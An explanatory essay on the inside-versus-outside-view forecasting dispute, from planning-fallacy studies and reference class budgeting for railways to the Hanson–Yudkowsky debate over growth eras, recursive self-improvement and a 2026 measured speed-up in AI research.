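# Yudkowsky's "The Outside View's Domain" and the dispute over reference classes for AI

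## Shopping, essays and textbooks: where past cases predict well

A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons about the details and inner workings of the case at hand, such as the steps in a plan and the obstacles it might meet. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets those details aside and looks up how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the distinction in the 1970s, and governments now use the outside view to set construction budgets. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because in June 2008 the economist Robin Hanson forecast the effect of machine intelligence from past jumps in economic growth, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the outside view does not apply to that question.

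Most of the evidence for the outside view concerns the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own projects to finish sooner, or cost less, than similar projects did. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) defines it as an error people make even though they realize that similar tasks have taken longer.

### Kahneman's textbook

In the 1970s Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. He recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after meeting every Friday for about a year, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. He then asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half to two and a half.

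He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long other teams had taken to finish from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that did, he could not think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how the present team compared, and Fox said it was slightly below average. The team argued for a few minutes and carried on as before. It finished the book eight years later. The ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then, and nobody ever used the book.

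Fox's own written estimate had been as optimistic as the rest. He knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attributed this to people's habit of treating each problem as unique, which leads them to anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. A textbook plan leaves out the kinds of events that delayed Kahneman's team, such as divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies. Each is left out because it is unlikely on its own, but over a long project something of the kind is almost certain to happen.

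The eight years fell inside Fox's range, but Kahneman doesn't count that as proof that the outside view works. He calls the accuracy "surely a fluke", and Fox was recalling a few teams from memory. Kahneman defends the outside view on general grounds, as a starting point. He begins with a baseline prediction, which is what you would predict if you knew only the category the case belongs to, and then uses the inside view to adjust it for what you know about the case itself.

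### Theses, Christmas shopping and essays

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) later gathered controlled evidence in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who had still not submitted two semesters later. Fewer than a third submitted by their best guess, and fewer than half submitted by the date they had given for the case where everything went as badly as it possibly could.

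The same students' guesses were still informative, because those who predicted a later date tended to finish later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. The inside view put the students in roughly the right order, even though its predictions were off by three weeks on average. A forecaster who gave every student the class average would correct that average error but lose the information about who would finish first.

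In a further study, Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. About 71% of the students' thoughts were plans for the work ahead, 3% concerned problems that might come up, and 7% concerned past experience of any kind. The researchers tested the outside view most directly in the fourth study, where they told some students to connect relevant past experiences with their prediction. For those students the optimistic bias disappeared. Other people who predicted the students' completion times also erred, but they guessed too late.

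Yudkowsky built his case on two other experiments, which he took from a review chapter, *Inside the Planning Fallacy* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 2002), and described in *Planning Fallacy* (2007). In the first, researchers asked one group to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. This group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only when they expected to finish, said four days before, on average. Both groups finished about three days before. In the second experiment, part of a cross-cultural study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When the researchers asked when they had usually finished such work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline. Yudkowsky does not give the number of participants in either experiment.

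The shopping experiment is evidence that detailed planning makes a forecast worse. It is only indirect evidence that a reference class makes one better, because nobody in it consulted past Christmases. The essay result is cleaner evidence for reference classes, because the same students supplied both the forecast and the record, and the record matched their actual finishing time to the day.

Deadlines are a likely reason that past cases predict so well here. In the second of their 1994 studies, Buehler and colleagues found that students' completion times followed external deadlines closely (a correlation of 0.82), while their predictions hardly did (0.23). In a classroom survey, students said they finished about three quarters of their projects on the day they were due. Christmas falls on the same date every year and the shopper is the same person, so the causes of last year's result are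 still present this year.

From the start, Yudkowsky recommended the outside view only for tasks "broadly similar" to earlier ones. He thought it would not work for messes on the scale of Denver International Airport, which opened 16 months late and some $2 billion over budget. Later evidence on such projects is more favorable to the outside view than he expected.

### Pricing a railway from other railways

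Reference class forecasting is the formal version of the outside view, and governments have used it most on large public works. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) sets out three steps. First, the forecaster picks a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics and narrow enough to resemble the new project. The forecaster then works out the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as how far each project's final cost exceeded its estimate, and finally places the new project in that distribution.

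For a budget, the third step comes down to choosing a risk. Suppose a sponsor will accept a probability *r* of going over budget. The forecaster finds the overrun *u* that a share 1 − *r* of past projects stayed within, and then

budget = original estimate × (1 + *u*).

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives cost overruns for past rail projects, using figures from Bent Flyvbjerg, the planning scholar who brought the method into practice. Half of those projects exceeded their estimates by no more than 40%. If engineers estimate that a new railway will cost $1 billion, a sponsor who accepts even odds of exceeding the budget should therefore set it at $1.4 billion. A sponsor who accepts only a 10% risk needs to add 68%, for a budget of $1.68 billion. The route, soil and contractor affect the calculation only through the engineers' estimate.

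Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for major projects in 2003. Park checked the results on 107 transport projects worth at least $100 million each. Sponsors of the 39 British projects had used this method, while sponsors of the 68 American projects had used Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the range of possible costs by drawing many random combinations of a project's risks. The British projects had an average overrun of 5%, compared with the 38% that a study for the British Treasury had found on large public projects before the rule.

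That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding 40% to a budget makes overruns smaller even if the forecaster knows nothing about railways. A better test is whether budgets hold as often as the forecaster said they would. British budgets were supposed to hold 50% of the time and held 62% of the time, while American budgets were supposed to hold 70% of the time and held 53% of the time. There were only 39 British projects, and if each budget had a 50% chance of holding, a result at least that good would occur about one time in ten. It is therefore safer to say that the British forecasts met their target than that they beat it. The American shortfall is too large to attribute to chance.

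The British projects behind Park's averages ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the method corrected the typical error but still left the sponsor of any one project very uncertain about its cost. For privately financed schemes, the average overrun rose from 1% to 9%, though these figures are based on just 11 projects before and 8 after.

There are other reasons for caution. British departments had discarded the older files, so Park took the "before" figure from the Treasury's study of 50 large procurement projects and compared it with a later group made up only of transport schemes. Park counted cost increases only after a project was fully designed, although much of the growth comes earlier. The sample also includes only completed projects. Fox would have made the same omission if he had told Kahneman seven to ten years without mentioning the 40% who gave up.

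### Which past projects count

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method published between 2001 and 2025. Most of the comparisons favour it. Across 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the best cost forecasts before design work, while regression did better once a detailed design existed. This is as one would expect, since the outside view is most useful when little is known about the project itself. But Iceland's road authority had little reason to switch, because its forecasts were already good, and a long case study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement. In a study of 57 hydropower dams financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some bad projects and some good ones, with no overall gain in economic performance.

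Sponsors can also adapt by submitting lower first estimates when they know an official will add 40%. The old distribution of overruns then no longer describes the new estimates. This worry appears in several of the articles in the review.

The choice of class is the difficulty that matters most for the later argument about AI. Batselier and Vanhoucke, whose work the review covers, tried four reference classes on a construction project, from construction in general down to office finishing works. They found that the method outperformed its rivals only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Servranckx and colleagues, working with 52 projects, found that matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate, but each added property removed projects from the class, and a forecast from a handful of cases is unreliable. The class of all road projects, for example, has plenty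 of data but widely scattered outcomes, and narrowing it to projects like the new one may leave almost no data.

The choice of reference class can change a budget substantially. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average cost overruns of 40% for rail projects and 73% for information technology. On these averages, a railway signalling system that is mostly software and budgeted at $1 billion would cost about $1.4 billion as a rail project, or about $1.73 billion as an IT project. Both forecasts apply the outside view correctly, but choosing between them requires the kind of knowledge about the case that the method was meant to set aside. Cantarelli and colleagues conclude that the selection will always involve managerial judgment. As future work, they propose giving several managers the same historical data to see how far their reference classes differ.

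The research on students and builders tested the outside view where closely related, completed cases already existed. Flyvbjerg has argued that its advantage is greatest for nonroutine projects, by which he means projects that a particular organization or locality has never attempted before, even if others have completed similar ones. For example, the Hangzhou Bay Bridge was a huge undertaking, but researchers could still assemble 30 other long Chinese bridges and use them to produce an estimate closer to the final cost than the original one.

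Fusion power plants are a harder case, because no one had built one when Brown, Lux and Cowan wrote about what they would cost. Their solution, according to Cantarelli and colleagues, was to use a reference class of non-fusion projects with similar novelty and complexity. That may well be the best anyone can do, but nobody can check whether those were the right projects until there are finished fusion plants to compare them with.

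## Hanson's growth-era forecast and Yudkowsky's dialogue against it

In 2008 there were no finished cases of machine intelligence to look up, which was also the problem with the fusion plant. In a blog post of 20 June called *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson suggested using the few occasions on which growth had changed speed. He complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a coming singularity took the inside view, and said that errors build up quickly when people reason about details. He used "singularity" to mean a sudden jump to a faster growth mode, his term for a long era in which brains, population or the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate.

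### From 34 million years to a few weeks

Hanson took the numbers from a paper he had first drafted ten years earlier, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). In it he used 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of which the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived from population estimates. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, in which the largest brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years.

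Hanson fitted two models to the output series. One adds exponential curves together, so a new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and takes over by outgrowing the rest. The other, which he preferred, allows the changeover to be sudden or gradual. It blends an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*:

output = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*).

With *a* = 1, this is ordinary addition. A large *a* gives an abrupt switch, and an *a* near zero gives a slow one. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He suggested that farmers and hunters had competed for the same land and labor, while farming and industry had complemented each other.

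| Growth mode | Doubling time (added curves) | Speed-up over previous mode | Doubling time (blended curves) | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 148 times | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 860 years | 267 times | 909 years | 246 times |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | 15 times | – | – |
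| Industry | 15 years | 4 times (57 times over farming) | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), his article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, put the earlier speed-ups at 60 to 250 times and the present doubling time at about 15 years. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a new doubling time of three weeks to three months. Yet the article forecasts a doubling time of "a week to a month", and Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, reported Hanson's figure as one to two weeks.

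The shorter figures seem to come from the blended model, in which the economy is still partway through a slow transition to industry and its doubling time will eventually fall from 15 years to 6.3. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the last column gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, the figures in the 1998 paper. Dividing by 250 and by 60 gives nine days and five and a half weeks, close to the magazine's range.

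The added curves give a much wider range. They split the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps, and if the next jump were like one of those, the economy would double every one to four years. Hanson's first announcement of the idea, a June 1998 mailing-list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of doubling times from one month to four years. The two models fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, so the data give little basis for choosing between a doubling time of two weeks and one of four years.

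Hanson also checked what each model would have predicted from the data up to 1900. The added curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The blended model, his favorite, predicted only 22-fold growth, although its estimate of the eventual industrial doubling time hardly changed. The actual doubling time has not moved toward 6.3 years since then. By the blended formula, output should have doubled about every 13 years in the first two decades of this century. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, it took 19 years to double after 2000.

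One can check the speed-ups in a similar way. A forecaster in the farming era who knew only the two earlier jumps would have expected the next mode to double every three to six years, but the actual doubling time was about 15 years. That error is fairly small on a scale that starts at 34 million years. But this is a single test, and Hanson drew the boundaries between the eras after the fact.

### Are there eras at all?

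The forecast depends on distinct growth eras, and later work casts doubt on them. Open Philanthropy describes a pattern in which the economy has, on average, grown faster as it got larger, so growth could speed up without any jump between modes. This smooth account also has difficulties, since output in 1820 was higher than a curve fitted to earlier centuries would predict.

The early data are too thin to decide between Hanson's eras and continuous acceleration. For the hunting era, Hanson used a population of about 10,000 two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC, and a few million just before farming began. Steady doubling fits those numbers, but so do many less regular histories. Hanson acknowledged that the brain figures don't measure output. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he called the data on animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" and turned to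 archaeology. His model implied that growth had sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago, with no separate revolution 50,000 years ago. He cited finds of stone-tipped spears and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan, both of which suggested gradual development. These finds count against a revolution 50,000 years ago, but they fit continuous acceleration as well as they fit Hanson's eras.

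The growth record also doesn't show what would cause the next jump. Hanson arrived at machine intelligence by causal reasoning. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so he argued that only something that replaced or greatly improved human labor could speed up the whole economy. Machine workers would be quick to make, and their cost would fall as fast as the cost of computing. This is a fairly detailed inside view. The past eras provide only the size of the jump and a rough date. Hunting lasted nine doublings and farming seven, while industry had already lasted ten, so by that count the next jump was overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the jump would come around 2075.

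Hanson ended his blog post by saying that taking the inside view lets people show off what they know, and that they justify it by finding reasons why the present case is special. He therefore told readers to "expect to hear excuses why the next singularity is also an exception". He also asked them to keep an open mind, "but a wary open mind".

### Plato and the candle

Yudkowsky (2008) responded the next day with *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue that never mentions AI. Its connection to AI comes from the timing and from the comments, where Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought studies of social change were no better than Plato's analogies. Yudkowsky answered that he doubted only whether those studies extended to machine minds.

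The dialogue starts from an argument in Plato's *Phaedo* that sleep and waking come from each other, and that life and death must do the same. Since death comes from life, life must come from death, so the souls of the dead must exist somewhere in the meantime. Yudkowsky gives Plato an opponent, Phaecrinon, who objects that sleep and death are different things. Plato replies that every manager of a late software project says "my project is different", and that research has shown the outside view to be better. When Phaecrinon points out that Kahneman compared cases almost as alike as flips of one coin, Plato calls that another special excuse. Under Plato's rule, no objection to a comparison could succeed, because every such objection points out a difference.

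Phaecrinon then brings up engineers. Very few arrangements of metal and fuel will land on the Moon, so the people who built the first craft to do it must have known in advance which design would work, and they had no earlier Moon landings to learn from. Plato says they relied on parts whose behavior they had seen many times. Phaecrinon agrees, but says they still reasoned from a detailed model of the craft and didn't just collect statistics on whole spacecraft.

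Plato gives a better answer when he says that we trust engineers' models because such models have worked before. He would use the outside view to decide when to trust the inside view, and would not rely on detailed models where they have no record of success. Phaecrinon treats this as a concession that the outside view has limits, but Plato's rule is consistent. It is also a problem for Yudkowsky, because in 2008 nobody had a record of successful detailed predictions about self-improving AI. Phaecrinon does better when he applies the same standard to Plato. Greek philosophers who reasoned by analogy between unlike things also had a poor record, so neither method's record justified trusting it on this question.

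Phaecrinon then says that someone who always finishes Christmas shopping a day early shouldn't expect to finish a textbook a day early. Plato suspects hindsight. Before anyone had written a textbook, he says, an author might have expected to finish even sooner, because shops have crowds while writing is under one's own control. The objection is fair, and Phaecrinon doesn't answer it directly. He argues instead that comparisons become less reliable as the cases become less alike. After watching many people sleep, we can predict with some confidence how long another person will sleep, and with less confidence how long a cat will, but we learn very little about death. Plato accepts this but says that a poor estimate may still be the best one available.

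Phaecrinon replies that there may be several poor estimates and no way to choose among them. A candle that burns out does not light itself again the next day, and Phaecrinon asks why life should be compared with sleep and not with a candle. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes. Phaecrinon answers that calling several things cyclical does not make them "random samples drawn from a great Barrel of Cyclical Processes".

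Yudkowsky's central argument is that past outcomes predict a new one when the same kind of process produced them all, much as balls already drawn from a barrel help predict the next ball. Yudkowsky (2005) had already told Hanson, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, that an outside view needs data close to "independent and identically distributed", the statistical term for repeated draws from one source. Hanson objected that the article under discussion set no such condition. In 2010 Yudkowsky gave a less strict version, that the new case should be at least as similar to the earlier cases as they are to each other.

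In that looser form, the condition is less damaging to Hanson's forecast than it first appears. His earlier cases are very different from each other. Natural selection enlarged brains, farmers multiplied by growing food, and industrial growth depended on science and machinery. Yet the speed-ups were within a factor of five of each other. It isn't obvious that an economy of machine workers differs more from industry than farming does from the evolution of brains. But the barrel comparison also depends on a large number of draws, and Hanson has only three speed-ups, or four if the unnamed mode counts.

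### Can anyone test a reference class?

Phaecrinon's last main argument is that people can make progress when they dispute causes but get stuck when they dispute reference classes. Two people who disagree about how a process works can derive different predictions and check them. If one person says that life is like sleep and another says that it is like a candle, they have nothing to check, and each can only accuse the other of ignoring the outside view.

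This seems right about sleep and candles but too strong as a general claim. Rail planners also have to choose between reference classes, and they can check which one would have predicted the costs of finished projects. Hanson's check from 1900 is a similar test, though a limited one. Disputes about causes can be tested in time only if the rival accounts differ about something that happens before the event. If two theories of self-improving AI agree about everything up to its arrival, they are no easier to test beforehand than two reference classes.

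Yudkowsky ends the dialogue with a good objection from Plato. Even if people argue more productively about causes, Plato says, they may only be "coming to agreement on folly", and either of two clashing outside views could still be more accurate than the best inside view. The members of Kahneman's textbook team, for example, gave similar estimates that were all far too short. Phaecrinon never claims much accuracy for his own approach. He says that reasoning about the insides of something new is very uncertain, and that even a tentative conclusion requires extremely lopsided evidence.

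### Hanson's reply

In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson (2008) was irritated at having to interpret a story. He denied claiming that his outside view was the only one or the best, or that it beat every inside view. He wrote that both kinds of forecast were valuable, usually about equally. In the comments, he added that outside views deserved as much attention as inside views and tended to get less. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's warning about excuses had annoyed him into writing the dialogue. He had a point, because a writer who says in advance that objections will be excuses is asking for more than equal attention, even if he also recommends an open mind.

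Hanson argued that uncertainty hurts both inside and outside views. When little is known, people disagree about which past cases to include, but also about which causes matter and what values to give them. He saw no general rule that favored inside views in such conditions. He accepted that comparisons become less useful as things grow less alike, but saw no sharp point at which they become useless. Social scientists, he said, often compare things that work differently inside. He asked for an inside analysis that others could review, particularly of how unequally the gains from such a transition would be shared. So far he had seen only the argument that nobody could rule out huge inequality.

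Yudkowsky answered with a ranking of three kinds of forecast:

- A precise inside view, like an aerospace engineer's, is very strong because it applies exact laws.
- An outside view with many samples is strong and easy to use.
- An imprecise inside view is weak, confusing and exposed to unknown unknowns.

Yudkowsky placed his own reasoning about AI in the weakest group, so Hanson was wrong to suspect him of claiming an engineer's precision. But Hanson was offering an outside view based on only a few dissimilar samples, which Yudkowsky's ranking doesn't include. The ranking therefore can't show whether that view was better or worse than the alternative in 2008, an imprecise inside view. Yudkowsky answered that a reliable outside view can't be extended to strange new things with different internal causes. He compared self-improving AI to the first replicators, the earliest things able to copy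 themselves, but only as an illustration, and he derived no numbers from it.

He then listed four differences. He thought any one of them would make it impossible to predict the new doubling time from the old ones. The first was "fully wraparound" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, including whatever it uses to make improvements. The others were thinking at the speed of transistors, manufacturing with molecular precision, and the ability of one mind to build another with motives of its choosing.

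Hanson had already argued in his magazine article that even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of the American economy. His own forecast included fast machine minds, so their speed alone could hardly count against it, though it might make his number too low or too high. The harder differences for him were self-improvement and designed motives. On self-improvement, he answered that economies had always found new ways to get better at improving themselves, and that this was a large part of progress. Yudkowsky's supporters in the comments stressed the words "fully wraparound", arguing that a person who learns to think a little better has not rewritten the source code of their own mind.

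## Moore's Law and the dispute over which past cases are relevant

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in November 2008, in a series of posts on the blog they then shared. Hanson's *Setting the Stage* (2008) listed what they agreed on, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. Their largest disagreement was over whether a single AI program could go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He traced the gap to the abstractions each relied on, meaning the categories they used to group different things when making predictions.

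Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a convenient case for comparing Yudkowsky's and Hanson's methods because transistors are easy to count. Hanson's growth eras, by contrast, rest on guesses about prehistoric populations.

### Extending a trend when its causes change

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, argued that extending a trend is reasonable while the process that produces it stays the same. He would not have bet against someone who extended Moore's Law from 2008 to 2015. But human engineers design the chips, and the pace of doubling presumably has something to do with how fast they think. Extending the trend past the point where machines take over the engineering assumes that the pace will stay the same even though the process behind it has changed.

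The futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended the Moore's Law trend to computers a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky (2013) recalls in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that he asked Kurzweil about this when they first met. Kurzweil answered off the cuff that superintelligent machines were exactly what would keep Moore's Law going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them.

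Yudkowsky's alternative was the imprecise inside view from his earlier ranking, which he now called the weak inside view. He trusted it only for loose, qualitative conclusions with very one-sided support. He argued that technology ought to advance faster if minds a million times faster than ours did the engineering. At that speed, the thinking time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing would fit into about 21 hours. He gave no growth rate or date, and allowed that computing might rise rapidly to the limits of physics and stop there.

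The 2013 paper contains a calculation that helps explain why he stayed away from numbers. Suppose the researchers themselves run on computers, so that each new generation of chips doubles their speed. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months,

at which point computers are infinitely fast. In continuous form, let *y* be the time the researchers experience and *t* the time on the calendar. Chip speed grows as e^*y*, and the researchers live through time at that speed, so

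d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −log(*c* − *t*).

This goes to infinity when *t* reaches the constant *c*. Yudkowsky didn't believe the result, since chips would reach physical limits and fast thinkers would also need fast tools and sensors. He kept only the conclusion that progress would speed up. That seems right, because a modest change in how quickly chips get harder to improve could move the date of the infinity by any amount or remove it.

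### What readers objected

One reader of the 2008 post pointed out that engineers already used computers to design and check new chips, and that each generation needed more machine help than the last to keep the doubling time from lengthening, because the easy improvements are made first. Machines had therefore been taking over part of the work for years without shortening the doubling time. The same reader said that people who planned on progress faster or slower than Moore's Law had done badly, while people who followed the graph had done well. The reader did not expect the law to hold forever, but saw no date after which some other method would be more reliable.

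Yudkowsky later answered that it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to build just as AIs started doing the research. This is an argument against a sudden jump in difficulty, but the reader had described a gradual rise that kept pace with the tools, which needs no coincidence. Yudkowsky also conceded in a footnote that Intel might have adjusted its research spending to keep to the schedule the industry expected. Another reader had already suggested, similarly, that chipmakers spend what it takes to stay just ahead of their competitors. If so, faster engineers might lower a company's costs without changing its schedule. Reasoning about causes therefore leads to at least two accounts of Moore's Law, and the engineers' speed is decisive in only one of them.

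But it is hard to believe the old trend would hold if chip designers thought a million times faster. In ten years they would have the equivalent of ten million years to think, yet on that trend their chips would end up about a hundred times faster. Yudkowsky put this case to the reader and said he didn't know how to take the disagreement any further. The objection is much stronger when machines do part of the design work than when they do all of it at enormous speed.

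Readers also complained that a prediction without a date is hard to refute. Someone who predicts that people will one day upload their minds to computers can still claim in 2060 that it hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky replied that he could not make up a date. But he could have given a spread of probabilities, and one reader suggested a way to do it by asking how he would distribute a million valuable tokens over the next hundred years. Yudkowsky's prediction was conditional on such minds existing, so it could be proved wrong once they did, but that was little help to anyone deciding in 2008 how urgent the matter was.

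Yudkowsky also wondered how often a one-sided causal argument had proved more accurate than a trend when the two conflicted, and he admitted that he couldn't think of a historical case.

### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson disliked the contrast between "surface" trends and "deep" causes. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, posted the next day, he argued that a category is relevant if it has proved useful for the question at hand. He took the example of a hammer, whose volume and mass matter if you want to know how hard it would be to carry around, and whose texture and color matter if you want to know whether it would look good on a wall. Comparing the hammer with a mask because they have similar colors is superficial for the first question but right for the second. For the creation of machine minds, Hanson proposed the categories that economists use to study innovation and growth, which made the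 arrival of humans, farming and industry relevantly alike.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied that the choice of category largely determines the conclusion, and that anyone who applies the word "singularity" to brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has already made most of the argument. He asked where the grouping came from, and illustrated the point with Socrates, who died by drinking hemlock. One can predict the death from the deaths of other people who drank hemlock, or from chemistry, because coniine, the poison in hemlock, disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. A chemist who knew how organic molecules behave could predict this without ever having seen a poisoning.

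The example is more persuasive about hemlock than about AI. One reader complained that it compares a small child's reasoning with a college graduate's. The chemist and the Moon engineers in the dialogue also have well-tested theories, but Yudkowsky had none for self-improving AI. Hanson made much the same point in the comments, saying that thousands of researchers had vetted the ideas of growth economics over decades.

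The first replicators, which Yudkowsky had already compared to self-improving AI, were a better example. A forecaster couldn't have predicted what they would lead to from earlier events, and would have had to reason about how replicators worked. But Yudkowsky conceded that he wouldn't have guessed it either, and might have expected them to fill their tidal pool and stop. The example shows that the outside view can fail on something new, but it gives no reason to think a weak inside view would have succeeded.

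### Checking the categories against history

Hanson had already tested Yudkowsky's categories against history. Yudkowsky gave special weight to changes in the process that produces improvements, such as sex, which changed how natural selection works, or writing and science, which changed how people think. Hanson reasoned that if such changes mattered most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, and writing and science should lie behind the later jumps. But the three jumps in growth were similar in size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

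Yudkowsky's *Observing Optimization* (2008) objected that counting animals, people or grain can miss an improvement. For example, if a new kind of wolf used 10% more energy and hunted 20% better, but the supply of rabbits was limited, the wolf population would shrink as the better wolves took over. Hanson replied that if these ideas didn't connect to the historical record, he hoped they connected to some other data.

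Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange, because if the growth record can't count against a theory, it can't support it either. Yudkowsky's defense was that he used his theory only to answer easy questions, such as whether self-improvement would fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth transition. But the two men's answers to nearly the same question differed by at least a factor of ten.

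In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson later gave a more careful version of his case, without claiming that a hidden law made growth jumps alike. He wrote that many dozens of factors had appeared, disappeared or changed in importance over the last few million years, but only three events had suddenly and lastingly raised overall growth. He argued that an AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, and probably wouldn't produce a fourth jump unless growth economics gave some reason to think it special. The past three jumps had also spread their gains more and more equally, which he took as evidence against one project taking everything. He called this a "useful if weak" starting point. In 2008, he had estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before.

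Hanson didn't turn the count of factors into a probability, but if "many dozens" means about 60, three jumps give a rate of about 5%. The chance that a single project causes the jump and keeps the gains would be lower. Still, a fairly good causal argument could greatly raise a starting estimate of 5%. The rate also depends on what counts as one factor, and Hanson gives no list.

### The Lucas critique

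Yudkowsky's answer in 2013 came from economics itself. While the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to restrain inflation, economists observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. When the bank began to tolerate more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect higher prices, and the curve shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas concluded that such a curve cannot be used to predict the effects of a new policy, because the policy changes the behavior that produced the curve. He thought economists should model what stays fixed, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and derive the curve from that.

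Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's Law and Hanson's growth modes. Both describe what happened while human brains did the thinking, and either could fail once minds can become faster, larger or better designed. He expected Hanson's estimates to be too low, because Hanson mainly modeled an economy with many copies of human-level minds and left out what better minds might add. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that every model omits important factors and that he had never said the omitted ones were negligible.

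The critique is a good answer to the demand for tested ideas, since it is among the best-known ideas in economics. A forecaster can use it to judge when to distrust a curve, but it doesn't supply a replacement. Yudkowsky presented his paper as a statement of an open problem, and the model still had to be built. He also granted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

### A measured speed-up in 2026

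The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining research at the AI company Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

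The size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much.

Extending Anthropic's earlier trend from October 2025 would have predicted about half the progress that METR found. This favors Yudkowsky's rule, even though the conditions were unfavorable to it. The objection from computer-aided chip design was strongest where machines assist human researchers without replacing them, as Anthropic's systems do. The pace still rose. The result does little to weaken Hanson's position, because he had always expected machine labor to speed up progress.

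His preferred tools also turn out to be useful for interpreting the result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so they must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labor and computing for experiments matter equally, then

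rate of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing),

and with computing unchanged, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Since ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

The formula is a production function, the sort of tool that Hanson had urged on Yudkowsky when they met at Oxford in 2008. Under this formula, the readers and Yudkowsky could both have been right. A tenfold gain in labor produces only a twofold gain in progress because experiments and harder problems limit progress. For a millionfold gain, the formula predicts that discovery would still go a thousand times faster if the rising difficulty is ignored, though nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that range.

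A single doubling of the pace doesn't show whether the process feeds on itself. Yudkowsky had compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it leads to fewer. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which is weaker than evidence that the gains will compound.

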